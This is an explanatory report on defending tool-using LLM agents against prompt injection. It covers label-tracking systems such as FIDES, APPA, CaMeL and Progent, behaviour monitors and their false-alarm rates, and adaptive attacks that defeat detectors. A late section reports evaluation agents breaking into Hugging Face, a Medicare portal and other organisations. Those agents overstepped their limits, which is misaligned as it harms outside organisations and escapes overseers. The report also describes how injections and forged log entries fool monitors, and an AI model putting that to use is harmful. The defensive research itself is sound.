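FIDES can also let a little untrusted information through. For example, if the assistant should add a meeting to the calendar only when an email requests one, the planning model needs a yes or no about the email. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to that single bit, and a company may decide that one bit is too little to carry an attack. The sender can still cause a false calendar entry, but can't make the assistant do anything else.

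On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its checks switched off. With the checks on, Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks against either agent. This result depends on unusually good labels. They marked every field used by at least one AgentDojo attack as untrusted, but a company labelling its own data doesn't have a list of the fields attackers will use.

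The checks also cost a good deal of utility, as these percentages of completed tasks show:

| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four groups, the ordinary agent's score fell from 84% to 42% when it had to pass the checks, while FIDES scored 50%. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16, partly because o1 handled the variables better. Other losses are deliberate, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the checks are designed to prevent.

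### What a check on a single run can guarantee

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examined a monitor that watches a program run, knows nothing about what the program will do next, and can only halt it. According to *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015), such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which require that some bad event never happens. Any violation of a safety property occurs at a definite step, so the monitor can halt the program just before it. "Never email an outsider" is a safety property, but "answer every client eventually" is not, because the assistant could always still answer later, and halting it would stop it from doing so. Monitors that can insert or suppress actions can enforce more kinds of requirements.

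Secrecy doesn't fit this mould. Suppose the assistant reads a confidential file and then writes to a supplier, "Let's talk next week." Whether the file influenced the email depends on what the assistant would have written if the file had been different. The strict requirement, called noninterference, therefore compares pairs of runs:

$$\text{for all runs } t_1, t_2:\quad \mathrm{pub}(t_1)=\mathrm{pub}(t_2)\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{out}(t_1)=\mathrm{out}(t_2)$$

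Here pub is every input to a run except the secret, and out is what the outsider observes. Clarkson and Schneider call requirements on whole sets of runs "hyperproperties", and *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) lists noninterference among those that cannot be expressed as requirements on single runs. A monitor observes only the current run. Even halting that run may not protect the secret, since *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (2022) notes that an attacker can learn something from the program stopping.

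Label tracking checks whether the secret was among the inputs, which can be determined from a single run, instead of whether it affected the output. Once the planning model has read the confidential file, FIDES gives the file's label to everything the model writes afterwards, because it has no precise way to trace influence through a language model. It would block "Let's talk next week" even if the model would have written the same words without the file. To catch every real influence, any tracker has to overestimate in this way, so it blocks some harmless actions. One way to block fewer of them, which Costa and colleagues mention but don't use, is to work out which inputs mattered and have the model write its answer again from those alone.

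FIDES does not guarantee noninterference. It controls data that passes directly into a tool call, a guarantee known as explicit secrecy, but not what an outsider can infer from which calls the agent makes. CaMeL has the same gap. Costa and colleagues decided against closing it in FIDES because, once the agent had read anything secret, it would have to give up practically every action that outsiders can observe.

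### Judging an agent against one that ignores injections

Noninterference is also too strict because it rules out intended disclosures, such as an assistant answering meeting requests with the user's free times. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead proposes judging an agent against a reference agent. The reference agent follows the same plan, fixed before any untrusted content is read, and runs under the same monitor, but its model never obeys instructions in untrusted content.

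In this framework, a leak is a pair of possible secrets that an attacker can tell apart by sending the same content in both cases and comparing what comes back. The agent is relatively secure if

$$\mathrm{Leaks}(\text{agent}) \subseteq \mathrm{Leaks}(\text{reference})$$

The assistant passes if an injected instruction makes it send the user's free times, because the attacker could have got them with a genuine meeting request. But it fails if the injection makes it add a password-reset code, because no email would have led the reference to send the code. The plan already determines what the assistant may disclose, so nobody has to write a separate policy listing it.

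Dongol proves that a simple monitor makes any fixed plan secure by this standard. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call at a predetermined point, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. Withdrawing the tools later isn't enough, because an agent that reads a stranger's email and keeps its sending tool until just before it opens a confidential file can still leak whatever was already in its memory.

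This theorem is of little use for the email assistant, which has to send something after reading the notes. Both the assistant and the reference agent would lose that ability, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the loss.

Dongol points out a stranger weakness in the standard, which can count an assistant as secure even when an injection makes it reveal a whole PIN. This happens if the assistant already tells anyone whether they have guessed the PIN correctly, because an attacker could then tell any two PINs apart by guessing one of them. Dongol also defines a stricter version for such cases. Both versions cover only leaks, so they don't address an injected command to delete the user's files. They also don't cover agents that choose each step as they go.

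Within those limits, the proofs are more reliable than a test score because they cover attacks that nobody has tried. They also take a lot of work to write. Dongol's theory and 25 small example agents run to about 31,600 lines of machine-checked proof.

### Incomplete rules and wrong labels

Zheng and colleagues' database experiment shows how hard it is to write a rule that blocks dangerous actions but allows harmless ones. In one of their cases, an agent is about to put a data snapshot into service when another program updates the snapshot's record. The update may be a routine audit entry, or it may report that the snapshot has failed validation. A rule that refuses to proceed after any change to the record stops the dangerous cases, but it also blocked 80% of the harmless ones across the experiment. A broader rule, which refused if anything in the system had changed, blocked all the harmless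 cases.

A more precise rule listed the conditions under which each action was safe. It allowed every harmless case and blocked every unsafe change of the kinds it was written for. The researchers then added five dangers that the conditions did not cover, and the rule missed all five.

A check can also fail if the data changes before the action takes effect. Some agents check a record and change it in two separate steps. When the researchers forced another program's update between the two steps, unsafe changes went through in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as with no check. With the email assistant, a recipient could likewise lose access to a file after the check but before the email is sent.

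Label-based checks depend on whoever assigns the first label. Narisetty and colleagues found that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, which reverses Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. If a developer adds a web-reading tool and forgets to label it, FIDES will trust strangers' pages as much as the user's instructions, and every later check will rely on the wrong label. Progent's default is safer because a tool without a rule can't be used.

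### APPA: a way out for blocked tasks

Because labels can only become more restrictive as an agent works, opening a single web page may prevent the agent from using the company's internal systems for the rest of the session. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that helps the agent find a permitted way to continue. When the system blocks a call, it reports what would make the call acceptable, such as completing a required earlier step, removing the confidential parts of a document, or getting approval for that exact call.

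APPA can also hand risky reading to a temporary copy of the agent. If a support agent has to process a bug report from a public website, the copy reads the page and returns only a ticket number and a severity and component name chosen from fixed lists. The original agent never receives the page, so it keeps its permissions. An attacker who deceives the copy can still make it return the wrong severity.

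Some tools read and send data in a single call, for example by fetching a confidential ledger and emailing it. APPA therefore works out what the agent's label would be after the call and applies the rules to that label. Checking the label before the call would miss the problem, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet. APPA treats unlabelled data as unknown and blocks sensitive actions that depend on it unless an approved procedure can supply the label.

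Kravchenko and colleagues tested three current models on AgentThreatBench, a public set of 24 tasks, and on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 longer office tasks. In half of the runs, the prompts encouraged the model to follow instructions in the text it read. They compared APPA with two configurations of FIDES, one that only tracks labels and checks calls and one that also hides untrusted data. The table gives the range across models in per cent, with utility first and attack success second.

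| Test | APPA | FIDES, checks only | FIDES, fuller version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench, standard prompts | 64.2–75.8 / 0 | 55.8–72.5 / 0–0.8 | 26.7–65.8 / 0–3.3 |
| AgentThreatBench, prompts encouraging obedience | 69.2–76.7 / 0 | 60.8–74.2 / 25.0–30.8 | 24.2–74.2 / 5.0–25.0 |
| Bench-Corp, both kinds of prompt | 87–91 / 0 | 36–45 / 26–35 | 36–46 / 27–35 |

On AgentThreatBench, no attacks against APPA succeeded in 720 runs, and its utility ranged from 64.2% to 76.7%. If the runs were independent, this result would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 0.4%. But the runs repeated the same 24 tasks, so they were not independent and the uncertainty is larger.

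The comparison with FIDES is weaker evidence, because APPA's developers wrote the FIDES policies. On Bench-Corp, those policies left out several constraints that the tasks tested, including exact recipients and sending a message only once, so FIDES couldn't enforce them. On AgentThreatBench, the simpler FIDES configuration completed more tasks than APPA with one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. That configuration's policy didn't check what passed from the agent's memory to the user, which helped with legitimate memory tasks but let through 103 of 150 memory attacks under the more permissive prompts.

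Switching off parts of APPA gave a more convincing result. With GPT-5.6 Luna on Bench-Corp, utility fell from 88% to 35% without the suggested remedies and to 56.5% without the temporary copies, while attack success stayed at zero. The remedies and copies therefore account for most of APPA's usefulness, while its security comes from blocking.

Kravchenko and colleagues left out AgentDojo because current models resisted its attacks without any defence. Progent's reduction in attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% is therefore better evidence of how well it protects GPT-4o than of how much protection it would add to a model released this year.

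### Asking a person

When the rules don't determine whether to allow an action, these systems often leave the decision to a person. CaMeL prompts the person about an untrusted recipient, Progent can prompt them about looser rules, and APPA can request an exception. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, attack success fell to 0% when a person reviewed the initial rules and every proposal to loosen them. Only 6% of rule changes needed the person's decision.

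Much depends on exactly what the person approves. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply to an email, and the approval permits the next email whatever it contains. An injection can use up that approval to send private data before the reply goes out, and the monitor then blocks the genuine reply. Tying the approval to the exact recipient and text removes this attack, although an attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data matched the approved reply. APPA ties each approval to one exact call for the same reason. The person must also be able to read what they are approving, which was not easy for Cursor's users in the WhatsApp attack.

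Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests tire users and expose them to social engineering, while Kravchenko and colleagues leave fatigue to future work. At Progent's rate of 6%, a busy assistant that proposes 200 rule changes a day would ask its user for 12 decisions daily. If one request in a thousand were malicious, the user would face a malicious request about every 12 weeks, after approving roughly a thousand harmless ones.

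## How does behaviour monitoring detect an attack, and how well does it work?

Deterministic enforcement can only block actions that its rules forbid. Behaviour monitoring is meant to catch the attacks those rules miss, such as sending the salary list to Bob when no rule covers attachments. In tests, detectors catch many attacks, but they also flag so many benign runs that nearly all of their alarms will be false if attacks are rare.

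### From a record to a response

Monitoring starts with a record of what the agent received and did. For the request to send Bob his document, the harness can log the user's words, the meeting notes as the model received them, each tool call with its arguments, and each result. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend that companies store every prompt, tool call and response where nobody can alter them, so that investigators can later reconstruct why the agent acted as it did.

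A log can be complete in this sense and still lack what a detector needs. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording twelve fields for each event. They include the time, the tool and the recipient, as well as where a value came from, how trustworthy that source is, which approval the action relied on, and the state of the system before and after. If the entry for the hijacked email didn't record the source of the address, it would show only that the assistant sent a file there. Recording the source lets a detector check that the address came from the notes and not from the company directory.

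The attacker may be able to write to this record too. Kekatos and colleagues tested a monitor that trusted any recipient who had appeared earlier in text formatted like a directory entry. One planted line in that format made the monitor accept the attacker as a recipient in 94% of the bank transfers and 99% of the emails it would otherwise have flagged. When they changed the monitor to trust only entries returned by a lookup the agent had made, the planted lines stopped working and the monitor's other results stayed the same.

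The detector then judges some part of the record, which can be incoming text before the model reads it, a proposed tool call before the harness runs it, or the whole run afterwards. It usually produces a score, and the company sets the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also interrupts more honest work.

When monitoring raises an alarm, the software can log the event for later, alert a member of staff, pause the run until somebody decides, or block the action. Only a pause or a block would stop the email from sending the budget to the outsider. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent as soon as it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person. They also recommend withdrawing the agent's credentials, cutting off its outside connections, disabling its tools and restricting its access to data.

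The time available to respond to an attack depends on when the alarm comes. Kekatos and colleagues replayed 1,931 successful attacks on a GPT-4o agent from AgentDojo's published records. Their monitors raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the attacks, only at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. When the alarm came early, the median lead was one tool call. A person alerted by email will not be able to act before the harmful call, so without an automatic pause, people will mostly find out about the attack afterwards.

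### Screening the text

A text detector estimates how likely the meeting notes are to contain an injection. It has a reasonable chance of catching the outsider's added line, because meeting notes rarely tell an assistant to forward documents to a new address. It has very little evidence of a data injection, where the outsider changes only the document's name.

AgentDojo comes with a classifier of this kind. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) reports that, with GPT-4o under the test set's main attack, 7.95% of attacks succeeded against the classifier and the agent completed only 41.9% of its tasks. A much simpler defence, which repeats the user's request in the prompt, let 27.8% of attacks succeed, but the agent completed 85.5% of its tasks. Compared with the simpler defence, the classifier stopped about 20 more attacks in every hundred and lost about 44 more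 tasks in every hundred. That might be a good trade for an agent under constant attack, but it is a bad one for an office assistant that is rarely attacked.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar loss during attacks. With one model, the agent completed about 29% of tasks when using the detector and 43% when using the repeated request. Part of the shortfall arises because some of AgentDojo's injections overwrite information the task needs, so no defence can help the agent finish. Both defences faced that problem, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. Lost tasks are not quite the same as false alarms, but a false alarm becomes a lost task if the screen stops the run or removes the text at every alarm.

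### Asking a language model to review the action

A second language model can review what the assistant is about to do. The harness gives it the user's request and the proposed call, perhaps with the earlier steps, and prompts it to judge whether the call serves the request. This reviewer might notice that the budget is going to an address outside the company when the user had named a colleague. It might also flag that Bob has no clear need for everyone's salary, a judgement that no text filter or directory check would make. But if the reviewer reads the altered notes, it will see that Bob supposedly asked for exactly that file, and it may approve the call.

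A behaviour monitor's verdict can only be as good as the evidence it receives. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) provides indirect evidence of how much this matters. Agents answered questions using simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. Gurram compared 1,085 pairs of runs, each pair using the same model and task. In one run of each pair, Gurram replaced one argument of the first tool call with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester for London. A program that recomputed the correct tool results found that wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of about 22 percentage points. A panel of three language models judging the same answers found an increase of only 2.5 points.

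The panel could compare each answer with a description of the task but not with the correct tool results, so it could not tell when a plausible temperature belonged to the wrong city. People did no better with the same material. Three annotators labelled a sample of the answers, and their majority disagreed with the program in 18 cases. The true tool results supported the program in 16 of those cases and the annotators in none. Staff who review a company's alerts are likely to have the same problem if an alert shows them only a recipient's name and the word "sent".

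The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. Across 17 combinations of model and prompt, Gurram found that agreement with the annotators ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The judges assessed correctness, not security, and models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are now well behind the best available, so these scores don't show how often a current reviewer of tool calls would be wrong. Even with better models, a reviewer's performance will probably still depend on what it can see.

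A monitor that checks actions also misses attacks that need no action. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* tested ContrAgent, which checks tool calls against written contracts, and found that 82% of the attacks it missed involved no malicious call. Some of these only diverted the agent from its task, and others achieved their goal in the text of the agent's reply.

### Comparing a run with other runs

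The third approach is to check whether the pattern of a run resembles those of earlier runs. It derives from Denning's profiles of normal computer use, but profiles tool calls instead of logins and commands.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) represents each session as a graph in which every tool call is a point. Lines connect consecutive calls, as well as any two calls where part of the first call's result appears in the second call's arguments. For the email assistant, the points would be the calls that read the notes, search for the file, look up the address and send the email. A second set of features, called embeddings, turns the arguments and results into numbers that reflect their meaning.

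The main data came from RAS-Eval, a set of 80 tasks with 605 benign sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. Attackers had altered the tools' inputs, outputs, or both. Zavrak scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

The graph detector scored 0.640 when it used only the names of the tools, the length of the results and a code number for the arguments, and 0.917 when it also used the meaning of the arguments and results. Content matters so much in the email attack because the normal run and the hijacked run can make the same calls in the same order and differ only in an address or a file name. A company that keeps only metadata to protect its staff's privacy loses most of its chance of detecting such an attack.

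The graph itself mattered little. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, scored 0.975 using only the averaged content. It detected 92.7% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7.1% of benign ones. Random forest, a related method, detected 96.6% of attacked sessions but wrongly flagged 19.1% of benign ones.

There are several reasons to expect worse in practice:

- On ATBench, a second set with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, XGBoost detected 64.3% of attacks and flagged 27.4% of benign sessions.
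- When attackers had altered only a tool's input, the graph detector caught about 21 of 57 sessions (36.8%). A changed recipient or file name is this kind of attack.
- All the RAS-Eval attacks targeted one model, while the benign sessions came from eight. The detector may partly have recognised that model's style.
- It classifies a session only after the last call. By then the assistant has sent the email.

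Zavrak also found a flaw in how researchers often test such detectors. If sessions from the same task appear in both the training and test data, a detector can seem to recognise attacks when it has only learned which tools go with which task. This overlap raised the metadata detector's score from 0.640 to 0.898. Buyers therefore have reason to ask whether the seller tested a detector on tasks it had never seen.

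Training first on normal behaviour did not help much either. Zavrak trained a detector on benign sessions alone, then refined it with labelled examples. With a tenth of the labels it scored 0.686, compared with 0.800 for a detector trained on the labelled examples from the start. In these data, the detector needed examples of attacks, and recording ordinary behaviour and flagging whatever departed from it was not enough.

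Zavrak cites an earlier detector of temporal attack patterns that was trained on 35,000 synthetic traces. According to Zavrak, its developers reported that it wrongly flagged 66.7% of benign data as attacks.

### Fixed rules used as alarms

Some monitors contain no model. Those of Kekatos and colleagues check a log against formulas in temporal logic, a notation for specifying the order in which events must happen. Anyone who knows the formula can predict the verdict, so these monitors count as rules under the test given earlier. This section includes them because the researchers treated a broken rule as a sign of an attack, and that inference can be wrong even when the monitor applies the rule correctly.

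They wrote five general rules. Each requires an approval earlier in the record before the agent takes a certain kind of risky step: deleting something, switching off a protection, making a payment, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. For deletions, the formula is

$$\square\,\forall a.\;\big(\mathrm{destructive}(a)\rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\mathrm{approved}(a)\big)$$

The square means "at every moment" and the diamond means "at some earlier moment". On AgentDojo's recorded GPT-4o runs, the five rules fired on 70.1% of successful attacks and on 36 of 123 benign runs, or 29.3%. With so few benign runs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 22% and 38%. Banking tasks had the highest false-alarm rate. The rules fired on 97.4% of successful attacks there, but also on 79.2% of benign runs, because legitimate banking tasks also involve moving money.

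Much of this comes from the test data. An AgentDojo user speaks only once, at the start, so they never get a chance to approve anything. The rules therefore fire at every risky step, and a list of forbidden keywords would have worked just as well. Kekatos and colleagues looked for approvals in τ-bench, a set of customer-service conversations without attacks, and found explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of the runs. The same rules should raise fewer false alarms in an application that asks users for approval first, though the researchers did not measure how many.

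Narrower rules did better even on AgentDojo. One that suits the email assistant fires only when the agent emails somebody who has not appeared in a contact list, calendar or similar record during the run. Compared with flagging every outgoing message, this rule cut false alarms on office tasks from 15.2% to 10.9% of benign runs, while detection fell from 42.5% to 39.2%. An equivalent rule for bank payments cut false alarms from 44% to 24% and detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. These false-alarm rates are based on only 46 benign runs for office tasks and 25 for banking. But across all the models in AgentDojo's records, the narrower rules removed 112 false alarms from about 2,100 benign runs and added none.

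Gurram tested a monitor that needs even less computation, about seven millionths of a second per run. Its main part, which stops a run at the second tool error, was useless against the valid but wrong arguments described above. It fired on 3.2% of 374 runs with a corrupted call and on 3.5% of the same tasks without one. Gurram injected errors rather than staging attacks, but replacing one patient's number with another's is the same sort of change as replacing Bob's address. The tool accepts the value, runs normally and reports no error.

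The experiment also shows that a monitor can look effective when it isn't, so a claim that a product reduced incidents means little without a comparison with stopping tasks at random. With GPT-4o-mini, the complete monitor stopped a third of all tasks, and the share of tasks that ended in a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Stopping the same number of tasks at random would have reduced it to 37.1%. Under the stricter check against true tool results, the monitor did worse than chance. It stopped 186 tasks, of which the unmonitored agent had got 100 wrong, while 186 tasks chosen at random would be expected to include 130 that the agent had got wrong.

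### Why most alarms can be false

Detection and false-positive rates don't tell a company how many of its alarms will be real. That also depends on how many runs attackers target. If *p* is that share, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then the share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a day and attackers target one in 10,000 of them. A detector better than any in this section catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal runs. It flags 95 of the 100 attacked runs and 9,999 of the 999,900 normal ones, so fewer than one in 100 of its alarms is for a real attack.

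If staff spent five minutes on each alarm, the company would need more than 100 people working eight-hour days to review them all. Automatically blocking the flagged tasks would avoid that expense but would interrupt 9,999 legitimate tasks to stop 95 attacks. The false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be true.

A larger share of alarms are real when attacks are more common. If attackers target 1% of runs, the same detector flags 9,500 attacked runs and 9,900 honest ones, so about half of its alarms are real. A detector that is useless for an internal assistant might therefore be worth having on a public chatbot that strangers constantly probe.

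The next table applies the same arithmetic to measured rates, again assuming that attackers target one run in 10,000. The last column is illustrative because none of these researchers measured a live service.

| Detector and test data | Attacks detected | Honest runs flagged | False alarms for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative detector | 95% | 1% | about 105 |
| Zavrak's XGBoost, RAS-Eval | 92.7% | 7.1% | about 770 |
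| Zavrak's XGBoost, ATBench | 64.3% | 27.4% | about 4,300 |
| Kekatos and colleagues' general rules, AgentDojo | 70.1% | 29.3% | about 4,200 |
| Their rule for unknown email recipients, office tasks | 39.2% | 10.9% | about 2,800 |
| Their rule for unknown payees, banking tasks | 70.0% | 24.0% | about 3,400 |

Test sets hide this problem because they contain so many attacks. In RAS-Eval, 86% of sessions are attacked. On a similar mixture, more than 99% of the illustrative detector's alarms would be true, even though the detector itself is unchanged. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a newer set of prompt-injection traces in which 1,881 of 2,828, about two-thirds, are harmful. The set adds written continuations to AgentDojo's recorded runs because the stronger agents in those runs mostly refused to obey the injections, which left too little harmful behaviour to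 test on.

The false alarm rate also depends on whether the detector judges each tool call or the whole run. The email assistant makes four tool calls to send Bob his document. If a detector judges each call separately, flags 1% of harmless calls and makes its errors independently, it will flag about 3.9% of harmless runs. That percentage rises for tasks that need more calls.

In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) review 85 papers and warn that journals and conferences favour positive results, which could make detection and mitigation look more effective than they are.

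Even an alarm that is probably false can be worth acting on if the possible harm is serious. A 1% chance that an agent is about to delete a production database justifies pausing it for a minute, though 1% is too small a risk to justify holding up an email. Costa and colleagues' warning that users tire of approval requests also applies to false alarms.

### New agents and valid credentials

A detector that compares an agent with its usual behaviour has no baseline for a new agent. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise companies to collect at least 30 days of data before tuning their detection rules, starting with the highest-risk agents. Help Net Security points out that those agents are running while the data is being collected.

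Existing profiles of human users are a poor guide to an agent's normal behaviour, because an agent may call services in an order and at a pace that no employee would. A coding agent that starts many processes at once can look like an intruder to older detection software. Monitoring can also miss an attack if someone alters the meeting notes during the first month, because the assistant's emails to the outsider then become part of its record of normal behaviour.

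I also expect the baseline to go out of date fairly often, because a new model, tool or prompt can change how an agent does the same job.

A login from a strange place or device often reveals that a password has been stolen. A hijacked agent gives no such sign. The email assistant logs in as usual from the company's own server, and it is authorised to read the budget and send mail. If the agent uses its owner's account, the log may not show whether the person or the agent sent the email.

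*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a related difficulty in finding unapproved agents on office computers. It argues that every agent has a "behavioural twin", an ordinary program that makes the same connections and runs the same commands without using AI. Installing a software package, for instance, also involves contacting a remote server and running commands. In a small test on one computer, two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. The paper's own detector flagged none, because it also identified which remote service each program was contacting. The study did not look for hijacked agents, but the hijacked email assistant also has a twin, which is the same assistant sending Bob the right file. To distinguish the two, a monitor needs information about whose address it is and what the user wanted.

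### How late two intrusions came to light

An attack in July 2026 was harder for monitoring to detect than those in any benchmark, because there was no planted text to find. From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them.

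METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation in August. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. These were ample material for explaining the attack afterwards, but they did not lead anyone at OpenAI to stop the agents during it.

According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July, in which its models breached three organisations during evaluations going back to April.

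In the other OpenAI case, the delay was longer. Agents accessed an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and OpenAI learned of it in August. At least a month had passed, so monitoring could no longer pause or block anything, and the only remaining task was to establish what the agents had reached.

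## Which defences hold when the attacker adapts to them?

Most of the test results so far come from attacks that researchers wrote without a particular defence in mind. When attackers can revise their text, they get past most detectors, in some tests nearly every time. Rules that limit the agent's actions have held up much better, but they have been tested against weaker attacks, and the strictest ones stop the agent from completing many legitimate tasks.

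### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates security

AgentDojo's standard attack always uses the same format. It is presented as an important message from the user, with an instruction to do another task first. A detector can score well by recognising that format, but the outsider who edits the meeting notes can use a different one.

Let $S_D(a)$ be the success rate of attack *a* against defence *D*. A fixed test measures this rate for one attack, $a_0$, chosen in advance. An attacker who can search a set of texts *A* that includes $a_0$ will use the best one, so

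$$S_D(a_0)\ \le\ \max_{a\in A} S_D(a)$$

The success rate of fixed attacks is therefore a minimum. The true rate can be much higher, and nobody knows how much higher until someone searches for better attacks. Narisetty and colleagues cite a detector called Attention Tracker, which separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard tests. On another data set it missed 69% of attacks, and all of them once researchers adapted the separator, the characters that set the injection off from the surrounding text.

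An adaptive test has to specify what the attacker knows, how many attempts they get, and what counts as success. For rule-based defences, Narisetty and colleagues want the attacker to know the rules. Besides rewording the injection, the attacker should try to forge the source of data, deceive whoever approves exceptions, and look for side channels.

The attempts also need to target the system being tested. In *A2M*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a model to improve malicious tools based on how an agent responded to them. The attacks succeeded 74.4% of the time against GLM-4.6, the model they were developed against, but only 24.5% of the time when reused unchanged against four other models. A test that borrows attacks developed for another system can therefore make a defence look better than it is.

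Attack success rate is the usual measure of a defence, but Han (2026) points out in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* that a low rate doesn't show whether the model refused or the surrounding software blocked the action. Han records these outcomes separately, along with cases where the model starts to obey and then stops. Without that separation, a useless defence can appear effective because the model itself refused the attacks.

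Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *AutoDojo* that many earlier defences for image classifiers also failed once attackers adapted to them. A 2020 study then broke thirteen more that had already been through adaptive tests. A weak adaptive test can therefore be almost as misleading as a fixed one.

### Twelve defences against a very strong attacker

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they tested, with attack success rates consistently above 50%. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used stronger attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025).

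*The Attacker Moves Second* tested twelve published defences against attacks adapted to them. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. Some attacks used the model's gradients to calculate which changes to the text would help. Others trained an attacking model with reinforcement learning, or had a language model propose and revise injections. Human experts also attacked the defences.

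Narisetty and colleagues report that attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, and sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after it. The success rate was above 90% against the filters PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 96% against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. The human attackers reached 100%.

All of these defences rely on a model to recognise hostile text or ignore it. Ma and colleagues note that the twelve included no system-level defences, their term for designs such as CaMeL and Progent that constrain what the agent may do. The 90% figure is therefore strong evidence against relying solely on detectors and special training, but it isn't evidence for or against rules that limit an agent's actions.

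The experiment also involves an unusually capable attacker, with full knowledge of the defence, plenty of computing power and expert help. It shows that these defences can be broken, but not how often an ordinary criminal would break them.

### AutoDojo: a cheap attacker who doesn't know the defence

Ma and colleagues gave their attacker much less knowledge and access. It doesn't know which defence the agent uses, what the user will ask or how the model works inside. It is limited to planting text where the agent will read it and counting how often the attack succeeds.

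The search begins with known injections, ranked by how many user tasks each one hijacked. In each round, Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the ranking, suggests why some injections worked better than others, and writes a new one. The test program plants the new injection, counts how many tasks it hijacks, and adds it to the ranking. After six rounds, the program keeps the best of the new injections.

The main test used 389 combinations of a user task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks. Ma and colleagues left out the office tasks, which are closest to the email assistant's work, because agents often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini, in per cent:

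| Defence | How it works | Utility without attacks | Success of the fixed attack | Success of AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7 | 58.6 | 52.4 |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 59.6 | 51.7 | 46.8 |
| PIGuard | Classifier deletes suspicious sentences | 43.9 | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| ProtectAI | Classifier deletes suspicious sentences | 47.4 | 7.2 | 15.4 |
| DataFilter | Language model removes instructions | 64.9 | 12.6 | 33.4 |
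| DRIFT | Planned tool calls, with a model judging departures | 49.1 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| Progent | Rules for each tool call | 63.2 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| ROPE | Checks where sensitive values came from | 59.6 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| CaMeL | Fixed program and checks on where values came from | 26.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

PIGuard and CaMeL both appear to block the fixed attack completely. Under AutoDojo, which adapts its attacks to the defence, PIGuard lets through more than a quarter of attacks, while CaMeL still lets through none. DRIFT, which depends partly on a model's judgement, also lets through more attacks under AutoDojo, though its rate against the fixed attack was low.

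Some rates are lower under AutoDojo than under the fixed attack because AutoDojo has to produce a new text and can't reuse the fixed one. A real attacker could use whichever worked better, so Progent's 7.7% under AutoDojo is an underestimate, given its 8.2% under the fixed attack. AutoDojo also developed its attacks against versions of Progent and DRIFT that used a cheaper helper model than the versions in the final test, which probably lowered both results.

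#### How the attack got past PIGuard

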